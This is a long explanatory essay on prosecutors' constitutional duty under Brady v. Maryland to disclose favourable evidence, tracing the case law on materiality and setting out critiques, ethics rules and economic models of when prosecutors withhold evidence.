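# Prosecutors' Brady disclosure duties and their enforcement record

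## What prosecutors must disclose and why the duty exists

In the United States, a prosecutor who holds evidence that helps the defendant must hand it to the defence. The duty comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process and binds both state and federal prosecutors. Lawyers call it the Brady rule after *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that first stated it in general terms. But a court will find a violation only if the missing evidence was material, which means, roughly, that disclosing it could have changed the outcome. Even if a prosecutor withheld helpful evidence, the conviction will stand if the judges think the jury would have convicted anyway. Lawyers and scholars disagree about how often prosecutors break the rule and how often they do so deliberately. The disagreement is hard to settle because the defence did not get the evidence in question.

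### Who holds the evidence

Police officers do most of the investigating in an American criminal case, interviewing witnesses, collecting physical evidence and writing reports. The prosecutor works closely with them to prepare the case for trial. The defence usually starts later and with fewer resources. Bibas (2005), in *The Story of Brady v. Maryland*, notes that defence lawyers are often short of money and lack the subpoena powers and investigative agencies available to prosecutors. Witnesses who sympathise with the victim may refuse to talk to them. In a conspiracy case that crosses state lines, half a dozen agencies may hold relevant files, and defence counsel has no right to search any of them. Defence lawyers are also unlikely to ask for evidence they do not know exists, such as a detective's notes.

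For a long time the law left the defence to find any evidence that helped the accused. In much of continental Europe, judges gather the evidence themselves. The English system, which the American colonies inherited, left each side to find its own, on the theory that the truth would emerge from the contest. A lawyer could not lie to the court, but he did not have to reveal a fact that hurt his case.

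Discovery, the exchange of information before trial, was accordingly limited in criminal cases. Many judges believed, according to an article on the history site Bunk, that a defendant who knew the case against him might invent evidence or frighten the witnesses. A federal reform had already given parties to civil lawsuits a pretrial discovery phase, as *Flipping the Script on Brady* (2020) recounts, while criminal defendants relied largely on preliminary hearings and informal exchanges. The federal courts did not adopt a criminal discovery rule until 1946. The difference was still at issue in March 1963, when Supreme Court Justice Brennan asked in a public lecture whether criminal cases should borrow the civil techniques or whether a criminal trial should remain something like a sporting contest (*The Criminal Prosecution*, 1963).

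Before 1963, the constitutional limits on prosecutors mostly concerned false testimony. In *Mooney v. Holohan* (1935), the Supreme Court condemned convictions that a prosecutor had obtained by knowingly using perjured testimony. In *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), it extended the rule to false testimony that the prosecutor had not sought but had allowed to stand. *Pyle v. Kansas* (1942) went a little further than *Mooney*, because the prisoner alleged deliberate suppression of favourable evidence as well as perjury. One federal appeals court read *Pyle* to mean that suppression alone was enough to violate the Constitution, but that reading had not become the general rule when John Brady's case reached the Supreme Court.

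### The withheld confession

In June 1958 Brady was twenty-five, broke, and expecting a child with another man's wife. He and the woman's brother, Donald Boblit, planned to rob a bank and needed a fast car. Brady's friend William Brooks had just bought one. Brady and Boblit ambushed Brooks on his way home, knocked him unconscious and drove him to a secluded field, where one of them strangled him with a shirt.

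Maryland tried the men separately, Brady first. Brady admitted taking part but testified that Boblit had done the killing. His lawyer conceded first-degree murder and asked the jurors only to spare his client's life, but they sentenced Brady to death. Before the trial, the lawyer had asked to see what Boblit had told the police. Bibas recounts that Boblit had made five statements. In four of them he named Brady as the killer, but in the fifth, dated 9 July 1958, he admitted strangling Brooks himself. The prosecutor showed the lawyer several of the statements but withheld that one. He later maintained that he had handed over none of them, but the courts seem to have believed the defence. After Brady's appeal failed, a new lawyer learned of the confession from the transcript of Boblit's trial, where the prosecutor had tried to use it against Boblit.

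Maryland's highest court held that the state had denied Brady due process, though it doubted that Boblit's confession would have helped him much, because Boblit also said in it that Brady wanted to strangle Brooks rather than shoot him. The court ordered a new hearing on punishment only, reasoning that nothing in the confession could have reduced the crime below first-degree murder. Brady asked the U.S. Supreme Court for a new trial on guilt as well, but the justices upheld the Maryland order.

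The case is famous for a rule that Justice William O. Douglas stated on the way to that result. Under it, a prosecutor who suppresses favourable evidence after the defence has asked for it violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution". Justice Byron White objected that nobody had appealed this part of the Maryland ruling, so the discussion was advisory, and that legislatures and rule-makers should decide how much discovery defendants get. Bibas, who does not oppose the rule, thinks White was largely right. He also finds it odd that the Court made good faith irrelevant in a case where the prosecutor knew about the fifth statement and, by producing the other four, gave the impression that there were no more.

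Douglas justified the rule as a way to protect the defendant from an unfair trial, not to punish the prosecutor. His reasoning drew on an older idea, which the Court had stated in 1935, that a prosecutor represents a government whose interest is in seeing justice done rather than in winning the case. But the prosecutor is also an advocate who is trying to win. The rule requires prosecutors to search their own files for the defense's best material, and the defense usually has no way to check whether they have done so.

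Brady never had his new hearing. He feared a second death sentence, the state had never held a trial on punishment alone, and for years neither side acted. The governor eventually commuted his sentence to life imprisonment, and Brady won parole after eighteen years.

### The three elements

The usual modern statement of the rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Strickler v. Greene* (1999). A prisoner who makes a Brady claim, alleging that the rule was violated, must show that the evidence was favourable to the defence, that the state suppressed it, and that it was material.

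Favourable evidence comes in two kinds, exculpatory and impeachment. Exculpatory evidence tends to show that the defendant is innocent or deserves a lesser punishment. Boblit's confession, for example, bore only on punishment. Impeachment evidence gives reason to doubt a prosecution witness. The leading case on it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Giglio v. United States* (1972).

When John Giglio was tried for passing forged money orders, the only witness who connected him with the crime was Robert Taliento, a bank teller who had confessed to supplying a customer's signature card for the forgeries and to cashing the orders himself. Giglio's lawyer pressed Taliento on whether the government had offered him anything for his testimony. Taliento answered that nobody had told him he would not be prosecuted, and in closing argument the prosecutor assured the jury that Taliento had received no promises.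 But another prosecutor, who had taken the case to the grand jury, had promised Taliento that he would not be prosecuted if he testified. The trial prosecutor swore that this colleague had told him no such promise was made.

The Court treated a prosecutor's office as a single entity, so that a promise by one lawyer counts as a promise by the government, and it did not decide which of the two was telling the truth. It held the prosecution responsible whether the failure to disclose came from "negligence or design". Because the case rested almost entirely on Taliento's testimony, the jurors were entitled to know why he might have slanted it, and the Court granted Giglio a new trial.

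*Giglio* also shows that suppression, the second element, has little to do with intent. The state suppresses evidence when it fails to hand it over, wilfully or not, and the prosecutor is responsible for what the police know as well as for what is in his own file. In *United States v. Agurs* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that any constitutional error arises "because of the character of the evidence, not the character of the prosecutor", so good faith is no defence. A ruling against the prosecution is therefore weak evidence of deliberate misconduct, because judges need not decide whether anyone hid evidence on purpose, and many never do.

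*Agurs* also held that the duty to disclose can arise without a request, because some evidence is so plainly valuable to the defence that a prosecutor needs no prompting. In *Brady*, Douglas had written of evidence withheld "upon request". Brady's lawyer had made a request, but Linda Agurs's lawyer had not. She had stabbed a man named James Sewell to death in a motel room, and her lawyer argued self-defence. Three months after the verdict, the lawyer learned that Sewell had pleaded guilty to an assault and to carrying deadly weapons, apparently knives. It makes little sense for a defendant's rights to depend on asking for something he has never heard of. The Court still ruled against Agurs because Sewell's record would have added little. The jurors already knew that he had brought two knives to the motel, and that he had died of several deep wounds while she was unhurt.

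She failed on the third element. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have produced a different result, and that probability need not exceed one half.

### When a defendant can raise the claim

The best time to raise a disclosure problem is before or during the trial, when a judge can order the prosecutor to produce the evidence. But defence counsel needs some reason to think the evidence exists before asking for such an order. After the verdict, a defendant can move for a new trial, as Giglio and Agurs did, but only for a limited time. An ordinary appeal is not much use on its own, because appellate judges work from the trial record, which does not include documents the prosecutor withheld.

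Most claims therefore surface in post-conviction review, which follows the ordinary appeal. A state prisoner normally goes first to the state courts. If they deny relief, he can petition a federal court for habeas corpus, arguing that the state is holding him in violation of the federal Constitution. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court considered eyewitness statements and other police material that came out only after the state courts had affirmed a murder conviction and death sentence.

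Tommy Strickler's case shows how long this can take. A Virginia jury convicted him in 1990 of abducting, robbing and murdering a student, Leanne Whitlock. A witness, Anne Stoltzfus, described the abduction in vivid detail and told the jury she had an exceptionally good memory. The prosecutor let the defence read his whole file, so Strickler's lawyers saw no need to ask for more. But a detective in a neighbouring county had notes and letters that never reached that file. They showed that Stoltzfus at first could not identify the victim and needed her daughter's help to remember being at the shopping mall at all.

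New lawyers took over for the state post-conviction proceedings and argued that the trial lawyers should have demanded all the exculpatory evidence. The state replied that they had no need to, because the defence had already received everything the government knew. Virginia law gave the prisoner no general right to search the files to check this. His lawyers first saw the Stoltzfus papers in 1996, when a federal judge opened the police and prosecution files.

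By then Strickler faced a further obstacle, because a federal court will ordinarily refuse a claim that a prisoner failed to raise in the state courts unless he can show good cause for the failure and actual prejudice from the error. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Strickler had cause because the state had withheld the papers and then vouched for the completeness of its file. In *Banks v. Dretke* (2004), the Court went further and placed the burden of correcting the record on a state that has concealed significant evidence, so that a prisoner need not guess at what was hidden.

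When a state court has already rejected a prisoner's Brady claim on the merits, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 requires a federal judge to defer to that ruling. The judge can grant relief only if the ruling was contrary to clearly established Supreme Court law, applied that law unreasonably, or rested on an unreasonable view of the facts. If fair-minded judges could disagree about whether the state court was right, the prisoner loses, even if the federal judge thinks the ruling was wrong. A federal court that rejects a Brady claim under this statute may therefore be holding only that the state court's answer was defensible.

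Bibas adds practical reasons why late claims do badly. Most prisoners at this stage have no right to an appointed lawyer and must argue for themselves. A judge who has read hundreds of petitions, few of them with merit, may not look closely at the next. Judges deciding whether the evidence was material also know that granting a claim can mean a new trial years after the crime, when witnesses have died.

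### Nondisclosure and violation

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Strickler. Nobody disputed that his trial lawyers had never received at least five of the Stoltzfus documents, and the justices had no doubt that the documents would have damaged her as a witness. But they concluded that the other evidence was strong enough to support the conviction and death sentence even without her testimony. The Court therefore found no Brady violation, even though the state had failed to disclose favourable evidence.

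Here, "nondisclosure" means any failure to hand over favourable evidence, material or not. A Brady violation is a nondisclosure of material evidence, and a great many nondisclosures do not meet that standard. *Strickler* notes that lawyers use "Brady violation" loosely for both.

It is disputed whether a prosecutor who withholds favourable but immaterial evidence violates the Constitution. Hoeffel and Singer (2014) argue that it does, and reject as "persistent and erroneous" the belief that prosecutors must disclose before trial only what they judge to be material. In their view, materiality matters when a court decides whether to undo a conviction, not when a prosecutor decides what to disclose. *Strickler* gives them some support, since the opinion refers to a broad duty of disclosure and says that not every breach of it makes the outcome unjust. In *Agurs*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court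 wrote that a prosecutor breaches the constitutional duty only if the omission denied the defendant a fair trial, and merely advised prudent prosecutors to disclose in doubtful cases. Hoeffel and Singer's position is the harder one to defend on the text of the opinions, though their rule is much easier to follow before trial. Many states also require more disclosure by statute or court rule than the Constitution does, so an omission can be lawful under *Brady* and still break state rules.

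Measures of how prosecutors behave differ greatly depending on whether they count all withholding of favourable evidence or only what courts rule a violation. Garrett and Gershowitz (2026), in *The Brady Materiality Standard*, studied state and federal rulings from 2015 to 2019. They identified 81 in which the court found a violation and more than 100 in which the prosecution had withheld favourable evidence but the court held it immaterial. Counting only violations would miss more than half of these nondisclosures, all of which had already come to light and reached a judge.

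## The materiality test, set after trial and applied before it

*Brady* requires withheld evidence to be material but does not define the word. The U.S. Supreme Court has since tied materiality to the result of the trial. In the ordinary law of evidence, a fact is material if it bears on something in dispute. Justice Thurgood Marshall later argued that *Brady* had used the word in this sense, which would require prosecutors to disclose almost anything in the file that helped the defence.

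### From *Agurs* to *Bagley*

*Agurs* set different tests for different situations. A court had to overturn a conviction if the prosecution had knowingly used perjured testimony and there was any reasonable likelihood that it could have affected the jury's judgment. If the defence had made no specific request, as in Linda Agurs's own case, the withheld evidence had to create a reasonable doubt that did not otherwise exist. The Court did not settle the test for cases in which the prosecutor had failed to produce a specific item the defence requested, though it hinted that the test might be easier on the defendant.

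The reasonable-doubt formula was a compromise. The Court reasoned that if every failure to disclose counted as constitutional error, prosecutors would have to turn over their entire files. A defendant who finds new evidence from a neutral source generally has to show that it would probably have led to an acquittal. But the Court thought the burden should be lighter when the state had the evidence all along.

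The present test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bagley* (1985). Hughes Bagley faced federal drug and firearms charges, and before trial his lawyer asked about any deals, promises or inducements the government had made to its witnesses. The main witnesses were two railway security guards who knew Bagley socially and had worked undercover for the federal firearms bureau. The government produced their sworn statements, in which each declared that nobody had promised him a reward. But the day before they signed the last of these statements, both guards signed contracts promising payment if their information achieved the bureau's objective. The bureau later paid them $300 each. The trial prosecutor said he had not known about the contracts.

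A judge sitting without a jury acquitted Bagley of the firearms charges and convicted him of the drug charges. The most serious of these concerned Valium pills for which one of the guards had paid him a total of $8. Bagley found out about the contracts more than two years later, through a freedom-of-information request. The same judge then ruled that knowing about them would not have changed his verdict. An appeals court disagreed and held that the nondisclosure required automatic reversal.

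The Supreme Court rejected automatic reversal and sent the case back to be decided under a new standard, which asked whether there was a reasonable probability of a different result, meaning one "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". Justice Harry Blackmun took the formula from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a case about incompetent defence lawyers, and five of the eight justices who took part accepted it. The standard applies whether or not the defence asked for the evidence. Blackmun added, in a part of the opinion that only one other justice joined, that a specific request can still matter because a lawyer who gets an incomplete answer may assume there is nothing else and drop a line of defence. He thought this had probably happened to Bagley's lawyer.

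### What the later cases added

The U.S. Supreme Court has never put a number on "reasonable probability", but *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) stressed four aspects of the test. The defendant need not show that he would more likely than not have won an acquittal. Nor must he show that too little evidence would remain to convict him after discounting the evidence that the withheld material undermines. If he establishes materiality, the court does not separately ask whether the error was harmless. Judges must weigh the withheld evidence collectively rather than item by item. Because only the prosecution knows what it has not disclosed, *Kyles* makes the prosecutor responsible for gauging the "likely net effect" of all of it.

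In *Strickler* (1999), the Court accepted that there was a reasonable possibility of a different result if the jurors had discounted Anne Stoltzfus's testimony, but it ruled against Strickler because he had to show a reasonable probability. Justice David Souter, who had written *Kyles*, dissented in part. He worried that judges would read "probability" as "more likely than not" and preferred the phrase "significant possibility." Because a reasonable probability can be less than one half, it is hard to say how much it differs from a reasonable possibility.

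In *Smith v. Cain* (2012), the only witness linking Juan Smith to a mass shooting had told a detective that he could not identify anyone. The state suggested reasons the jury might have believed the witness anyway, but the Court thought such speculation could not restore confidence in the verdict. Chief Justice John Roberts called the statements "plainly material". He also remarked that evidence undermining an eyewitness may be immaterial if the state's other evidence is strong enough. Garrett and Gershowitz say this misstates the standard, but the remark seems to me careless rather than wrong.

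Strong independent evidence makes a different verdict less likely, and a judge is right to weigh it, but the judge must also ask what the defence could have done with the withheld material.

*Wearry v. Cain* (2016) applied the collective rule to a Louisiana death sentence that depended largely on a jail informant. The prosecution had not disclosed that the informant had talked of wanting revenge on Michael Wearry, or that a second witness had sought a deal. It had also withheld the medical records of a man who, according to the informant, ran and lifted the victim. The records showed that the man had knee surgery nine days before the crime. The state court had considered these items separately and found none sufficient. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument, holding that Wearry had to show only that the new evidence undermined confidence in the verdict.

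The defendants lost in *Turner v. United States* (2017) even though the Court considered the withheld evidence as a whole. Several young men had gone to prison for the 1984 murder of Catherine Fuller in Washington, D.C. The government had withheld evidence including the identity of a man whom witnesses saw near the body and who later attacked other women. The justices held, six to two, that the withheld evidence was too weak or too far from the main issues to be material. Several witnesses, including two men who admitted taking part, had described a group attack, and the jury would have had to disbelieve all of them to accept that one or two people had acted alone.

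### Small items that add up

Suppose a robbery case rests on a shop clerk's identification of the defendant. The prosecution has four items the defence has never seen. The clerk first described a shorter man and was hoping for help with a criminal charge of his own. A customer who saw the robber failed to pick the defendant out of a line-up, and the light above the till was broken.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each item, if disclosed, has an 8% chance of leading the jury not to convict, independently of the others. A court would lose confidence in the verdict once the chance of a different result reached 20%. The chance that none of the four items would change the result is 0.92⁴, or about 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that at least one would. The table gives the same calculation for fewer items, and for a prosecutor who thinks each item is only half as damaging.

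| Items withheld | Chance of a different result at 8% each | Chance of a different result at 4% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4% |
| 2 | 15% | 8% |
| 3 | 22% | 12% |
| 4 | 28% | 15% |

A prosecutor who considers the items one at a time will withhold all four, because 8% is well below 20%. Withholding all four is a violation under *Kyles*, even though no single item is material on its own. If the prosecutor discloses any two, the chance for the other two falls to 15%, and the Constitution no longer requires him to disclose them.

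The right-hand column shows that a prosecutor can add up the effect of all four items, as *Kyles* requires, and still withhold them because he underrates each one by a few percentage points. A prosecutor who believes the clerk, and has spent months preparing to prove the clerk right, could easily make that mistake.

In real cases, items of evidence are rarely independent. Two items that make the same point add less than the table shows, while two that rule out each other's innocent explanations may add more. Jurors who assumed the shop was well lit might not be troubled by the clerk's poor description, but it would look worse once they heard about the broken light. To get the total right, a prosecutor has to consider how a defence lawyer would combine the items.

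### Predicting a trial that has not happened

An appellate judge applying the test knows from the transcript what the defence argued, how the witnesses performed and what else the jury heard. The prosecutor must decide what to disclose without any of this. In *Agurs*, the Supreme Court conceded that nobody can reliably predict an item's significance until the record is complete. Garrett and Gershowitz quote the law professor John Douglass, who found it curious that a prosecutor must disclose before trial a category of information that no one can define until afterwards.

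The defence theory may be the hardest thing for a prosecutor to predict, partly because it depends on what the prosecutor discloses. At the Fuller trial, the defendants did not dispute that a group had killed Fuller. Each denied taking part, and some blamed the others. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the withheld evidence would have let them unite behind the claim that there had been no group attack. The majority judged the evidence largely against the trial that had taken place, while Kagan considered how the trial might have gone with this different defence. Her approach fits the wording of *Bagley* well, but it would require a prosecutor to foresee a defence that the other side has not yet thought of.

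Marshall gave a simpler example in his *Bagley* dissent. A man named Butler was tried for murder, and his lawyer argued temporary insanity. An eyewitness had told the police that Butler and the victim struggled before the shooting, which might have supported a claim that the gun went off by accident. The statement seems irrelevant to an insanity defence, but the lawyer might have chosen a different defence if he had known about it.

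Prosecutors can also err earlier, by failing to see that evidence is favourable. In 1997 a Texas jury convicted Michael Newberry of capital murder for killing Granville Hanks during a robbery or attempted robbery. His co-defendant, Deon Moore, had told a grand jury that he did not know there would be a robbery and thought they were going to sell drugs. The defence never received that testimony. In the state's U.S. Supreme Court brief, *Respondent's Brief in Opposition to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the present district attorney, Warren (2026), writes that the trial prosecutor later testified that she did not have to disclose it because it incriminated Newberry. It did incriminate him, but it also undercut the robbery allegation that made the killing a capital crime.

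The later history of the case shows how much lawyers can disagree when they apply the test to the same record. The judge who heard Newberry's claim found the evidence material, and Warren agreed. Texas's highest criminal court refused relief in September 2025 without explanation, with one of its nine judges dissenting, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *SCOTUS orders Texas court to reconsider man's murder conviction*. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court set that ruling aside in *Michael Jerome Newberry v. Texas* (2026) and told the Texas court to reconsider in light of the state's position that a Brady violation had occurred. The justices did not decide whether the evidence was material.

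### Marshall's objection

Marshall wrote that the *Bagley* standard invites a prosecutor "to gamble, to play the odds", in the hope that the withheld evidence will later turn out not to have mattered. The prosecutor loses nothing if the evidence never surfaces. If it does, the defendant must show that it would have made a difference, before judges who already know the verdict was guilty and are inclined to uphold it.

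Marshall argued mainly that an advocate convinced of the defendant's guilt will tend to find contrary evidence unpersuasive. He did not think most prosecutors were dishonest. He retold a story from Jon Newman, who as a federal prosecutor had addressed a room of state prosecutors in 1967. Newman described a bank robbery in which several witnesses identified the suspect at a line-up and another customer said he was not the man. When Newman asked who would disclose that customer's name, two prosecutors raised their hands.

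The story is weak evidence against the *Bagley* test in particular. The prosecutors were answering four years after *Brady* and nine years before *Agurs*, when no court had yet told them to predict the effect on a verdict. The story supports Marshall's point about advocates better than his point about gambling.

His alternative separated the duty to disclose from the remedy for breaching it. Before trial, prosecutors would have to disclose everything that might reasonably be considered favourable to the defence, erring on the side of disclosure. If they withheld such evidence, a court would order a new trial unless the prosecution proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the evidence would not have affected the outcome. He suggested that deliberate misconduct might call for automatic reversal.

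Either approach lets a conviction stand if the evidence did not matter, so one could object that Marshall's would change little. He replied that prosecutors would treat an instruction to disclose all favourable evidence differently from an instruction to disclose some of it, that courts could discipline those who persistently ignored the broader duty, and that moving the burden of proof would make withholding evidence a less attractive gamble. The last reply seems the strongest. The first depends on prosecutors obeying a rule even when they could break it and keep the conviction, and Marshall offered no evidence on how many would.

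### The case for the test

The majority's main argument in *Bagley* was about finality. If any undisclosed favourable evidence, however minor, were enough to overturn a conviction, the majority reasoned, prosecutors would face an impossible burden and few verdicts would be secure. A retrial is expensive, and after ten or twenty years it may be impossible. Garrett and Gershowitz describe a Wisconsin case in which the prosecution failed to disclose one pending charge against a witness whose twenty earlier convictions the jury already knew about. It would be odd to hold a retrial over that omission. Although they criticise many individual rulings, they do not want to abolish the test.

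There are also reasons to limit what prosecutors disclose before trial. A defendant who learns a witness's name may threaten her or have someone else do so. Files can contain medical records, accounts of earlier abuse and the identities of informants in other investigations. A prosecutor with a heavy caseload may have hours of video and thousands of messages to review, and has to limit the search. The Court added that American trials remain contests between two sides and that *Brady* was only a limited departure from that model.

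These arguments support different rules. Finality is a good reason for appellate courts to ask whether an omission mattered, and Marshall accepted that they should. But it does not justify letting a prosecutor withhold a favourable document found before trial, when there is no verdict to protect. Witness safety bears on pretrial disclosure, but materiality is a poor test for it, because a frightened eyewitness's statement may be highly material and a harmless lab note may not be. A judge can address the danger directly by delaying disclosure or restricting who sees the document, and Marshall would have allowed exceptions for security.

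A rule that requires prosecutors to disclose all favourable evidence, material or not, gives them more to copy and hand over. It also removes a step, because prosecutors applying the materiality test must find the favourable evidence and then estimate its effect on a jury. Under the broader rule, they must still search for the evidence, and there can still be disputes over what counts as favourable.

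The *Bagley* test is therefore easier to defend as a rule for deciding when to overturn a conviction, and it has little merit as a guide to what prosecutors should disclose before trial.

### Rules that ask for more

Professional ethics rules already take something like Marshall's approach. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.8(d), a template for the conduct rules that states adopt, requires prosecutors to make timely disclosure of all evidence or information known to them that tends to negate guilt or mitigate the offence. The association's ethics committee confirmed in 2009 that the rule has no materiality requirement, so the duty does not depend on the evidence's likely effect on the verdict. The rule is narrower than *Brady* in that it covers only what the prosecutor actually knows, not what the police have withheld from them. A breach can lead to professional discipline but does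 not by itself give the defendant a new trial.

Some state courts reject the committee's reading. The highest courts of Ohio and Louisiana have held that their versions of the rule require no more than *Brady* does, reasoning that prosecutors should not face two conflicting standards. The District of Columbia's highest court disagreed in 2015. It held that, whether or not the evidence was material, a prosecutor had broken the local rule by failing to disclose a shooting victim's early statement that he did not know who had shot him.

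The U.S. Justice Department adopted a policy for federal prosecutors in 2006. It required them to disclose information inconsistent with any element of the charged crime, even if they did not believe it would make the difference between conviction and acquittal. The requirement for impeachment evidence was narrower, covering information that cast substantial doubt on the accuracy of evidence the prosecutor meant to rely on. Defendants could not enforce the policy in court, so a federal prosecutor who ignored it risked trouble with the department rather than the loss of a conviction.

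Some judges have dropped the materiality test from pretrial disclosure on their own authority. In *United States v. Safavian* (2005), a federal trial judge ruled that prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence without predicting whether withholding it would later seem to have affected the verdict. Massachusetts's highest court took a similar view in 2020, and legislatures in Texas and New York, among others, have enacted broader disclosure duties.

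Some states have eased the test that applies after conviction. As Garrett and Gershowitz note, New York requires only a reasonable possibility of a different result when the defence specifically requested the evidence, and New Hampshire puts the burden of proof on the prosecution. They doubt that either change would alter many outcomes, since few of the rejected claims they studied were close.

### When the prosecution lets a lie stand

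The Supreme Court uses a test that is easier for defendants to meet when, as in *Napue*, the prosecution knowingly used false testimony or let it stand. A defendant who shows this gets a new trial if there is any reasonable likelihood that the testimony could have affected the jury's judgment.

| | Brady claim | False-testimony claim under *Napue* |
|---|---|---|
| What the prosecutor knew | Irrelevant | The testimony was false |
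| Effect on the verdict | Reasonable probability of a different result | Any reasonable likelihood that it could have affected the jury |
| Who must prove the effect | The defendant | Ordinarily the prosecution, which must show beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless |

In *Agurs*, the Court justified the difference by saying that knowing use of perjury involves misconduct by the prosecutor and corrupts the trial's search for the truth. Marshall replied that withholding evidence about a key witness corrupts that search just as much.

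The leading recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Justin Sneed beat Barry Van Treese to death at an Oklahoma City motel in 1997. In exchange for avoiding the death penalty, he testified that the motel's manager, Richard Glossip, had asked him to do it. Nothing else directly connected Glossip to the killing. At a second trial in 2004, Sneed told the jury that he had been given lithium in jail after asking for cold medicine, that he did not know why, and that he had never seen a psychiatrist.

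Almost two decades later, the state disclosed boxes of documents it had withheld. One box held the prosecutor's notes from a pretrial interview with Sneed, which included the words "lithium" and "Dr. Trumpet". The jail's only psychiatrist was a Dr. Trombka. Other records showed that Sneed had received lithium for bipolar disorder. Oklahoma's attorney general concluded that the prosecutor had knowingly let false testimony stand and asked for a new trial. The state's highest criminal court refused, reasoning in part that the defence knew or should have known that Sneed was taking lithium.

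The Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial. It noted that Sneed had told the truth about taking the drug but lied about why, and that correcting the lie was the state's duty. The jury's view of Sneed decided the case, so evidence that he was willing to lie under oath could have affected the verdict. His disorder, combined with his drug use, also made it easier to believe that he had acted on his own impulse.

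Because the Court ruled for Glossip under *Napue*, it did not reach his *Brady* claim, which would have been harder to win. The jurors already knew that Sneed had killed a man, made a deal to save his own life and changed his story. A judge could have found that a psychiatric diagnosis added too little to make a different verdict reasonably probable. If nobody had asked Sneed about lithium at trial, Glossip would have had to overcome that argument, even though the same records would have been missing from his lawyers' files.

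## Economic models of when prosecutors withhold evidence

Marshall was making an economic argument when he complained that the *Bagley* standard invites prosecutors to play the odds. Economists have since modeled how such a prosecutor would behave, given what she could gain by withholding evidence and what she would lose if caught. Their models help identify which rules would make withholding worthwhile for her, but they don't estimate how often prosecutors do it.

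### Why silence reveals so little

Theories of disclosure usually start with a market. Suppose a seller has an inspection report that scores his car from one to ten, and buyers know he has it. A seller with a ten will show the report. Buyers then assume that anyone who keeps quiet has a nine at best, so a seller with a nine shows his too, and so on until only the worst cars come without a report. Economists call this unravelling. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) credits the idea of drawing sceptical inferences from silence to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981.

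Unravelling requires buyers to know that the report exists. In *Reducing Unjust Convictions*, Daughety and Reinganum (2020) note that outsiders cannot tell whether a prosecutor has exculpatory evidence. Suppose ten of 100 defendants are innocent, and prosecutors find proof of innocence in three of those ten cases. If they always disclose it, seven of the remaining 97 defendants are innocent, or about 7%. If they always hide it, all 100 cases look alike, and 10% of the defendants are innocent. Even a juror who doesn't trust prosecutors at all therefore has no reason to think innocence more likely than before when the prosecutor discloses nothing.

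Competition between the two sides can also bring out evidence, because each has a motive to produce what the other would rather omit. But this helps a defendant only if his own lawyer can find the evidence.

### A prosecutor, a defendant and a judge

Daughety and Reinganum had already modelled the suppression of evidence in a 2018 paper that left out plea bargaining and followed a case to trial. In their model, the prosecutor may find evidence that would clear the defendant, and only she knows whether she has. The two assume that this evidence is perfect, meaning that it would guarantee an acquittal and exists only if the defendant is innocent, so a prosecutor who hides it knows she is trying to convict an innocent person.

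The prosecutor gains from winning because convictions help her career. She weighs this against her distress at knowingly convicting an innocent person, which varies among prosecutors and which nobody else can observe. If she hides the evidence and wins, the defendant may still discover it later. A judge then voids the conviction and decides whether to order an investigation of the prosecutor. Investigating keeps the judge from other work, and judges differ in how much that matters to them. The prosecutor faces a penalty only if the judge orders an investigation and it confirms that she hid the evidence.

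In equilibrium, when each person responds as well as possible to what the others do, some prosecutors suppress evidence and some judges investigate and punish them. Prosecutors who feel the least distress about suppressing evidence are the most tempted to do it. Since a prosecutor does not know how a future judge will weigh the downsides of investigating and punishing, a few determined judges make suppression riskier for all prosecutors. But a judge can act only after the defendant finds evidence that the prosecutor tried hard to hide.

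Some evidence supports the assumption about careers. Among the studies that Daughety and Reinganum review, one by Boylan found that federal chief prosecutors who obtained longer prison sentences tended to have more successful careers. Another, by McCannon, linked re-election pressure to more reversals on appeal. Both suggest that prosecutors respond to incentives, though neither measured the withholding of evidence.

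The 2018 model also covers teams of prosecutors who can decide how information flows among them. They end up separating the job of receiving and controlling exculpatory evidence from the rest of the work, probably partly because a colleague who never sees the evidence won't feel guilty about withholding it. *Giglio* had a similar structure, whether or not by design, since one prosecutor made the promise to the witness and another told the jury there was none. The Supreme Court protected Giglio's right to a new trial by treating the office as a single entity, but this approach does not penalise a prosecutor who deliberately avoids learning about the evidence.

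Office culture could affect the same calculation. Where colleagues celebrate wins and regard disclosure as weakness, a prosecutor may feel less distress about hiding evidence and expect them to keep quiet. Concern for her reputation can discourage her from hiding it. In a separate model, *Enforcement Malfeasance, Witness Participation, Crime, and Reform* (2019), Daughety and Reinganum assume that witnesses cooperate less with a prosecutor who has a reputation for malfeasance, and that voters replace her if their opinion of her falls far enough. Those voters judge her by the outcomes of her cases, from which they can learn little about evidence that stayed hidden.

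### What the materiality test does to the odds

Because Daughety and Reinganum's evidence proves innocence outright, nobody in their model can dispute that it is material. A simpler condition shows what happens when people can. Leaving conscience aside, withholding pays when

G > p × F

where G is the prosecutor's gain from withholding, p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. The gain is the value of a conviction multiplied by the amount withholding adds to the chance of getting one. If the only consequence of discovery is a new trial, F is little more than the trouble of trying the case again.

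In a hypothetical example, a conviction is worth 100 units to the prosecutor, a penalty lowers her payoff by 300, and withheld evidence has a 10% chance of being discovered. Disclosing a minor item would cut the chance of conviction by 8 percentage points, a moderate item by 25 and a major item by 50.

| Item | Gain from withholding | Chance a court finds it material | Expected penalty if every discovered nondisclosure counts | Expected penalty if only material ones count |
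|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 8 | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| Moderate | 25 | 40% | 30 | 12 |
| Major | 50 | 80% | 30 | 24 |

The prosecutor would hand over the minor and moderate items if every discovered nondisclosure brought a penalty, but she withholds all three items if only material nondisclosures do. The materiality test cuts her chance of a penalty from 10% to 1% for the minor item and to 4% for the moderate item.

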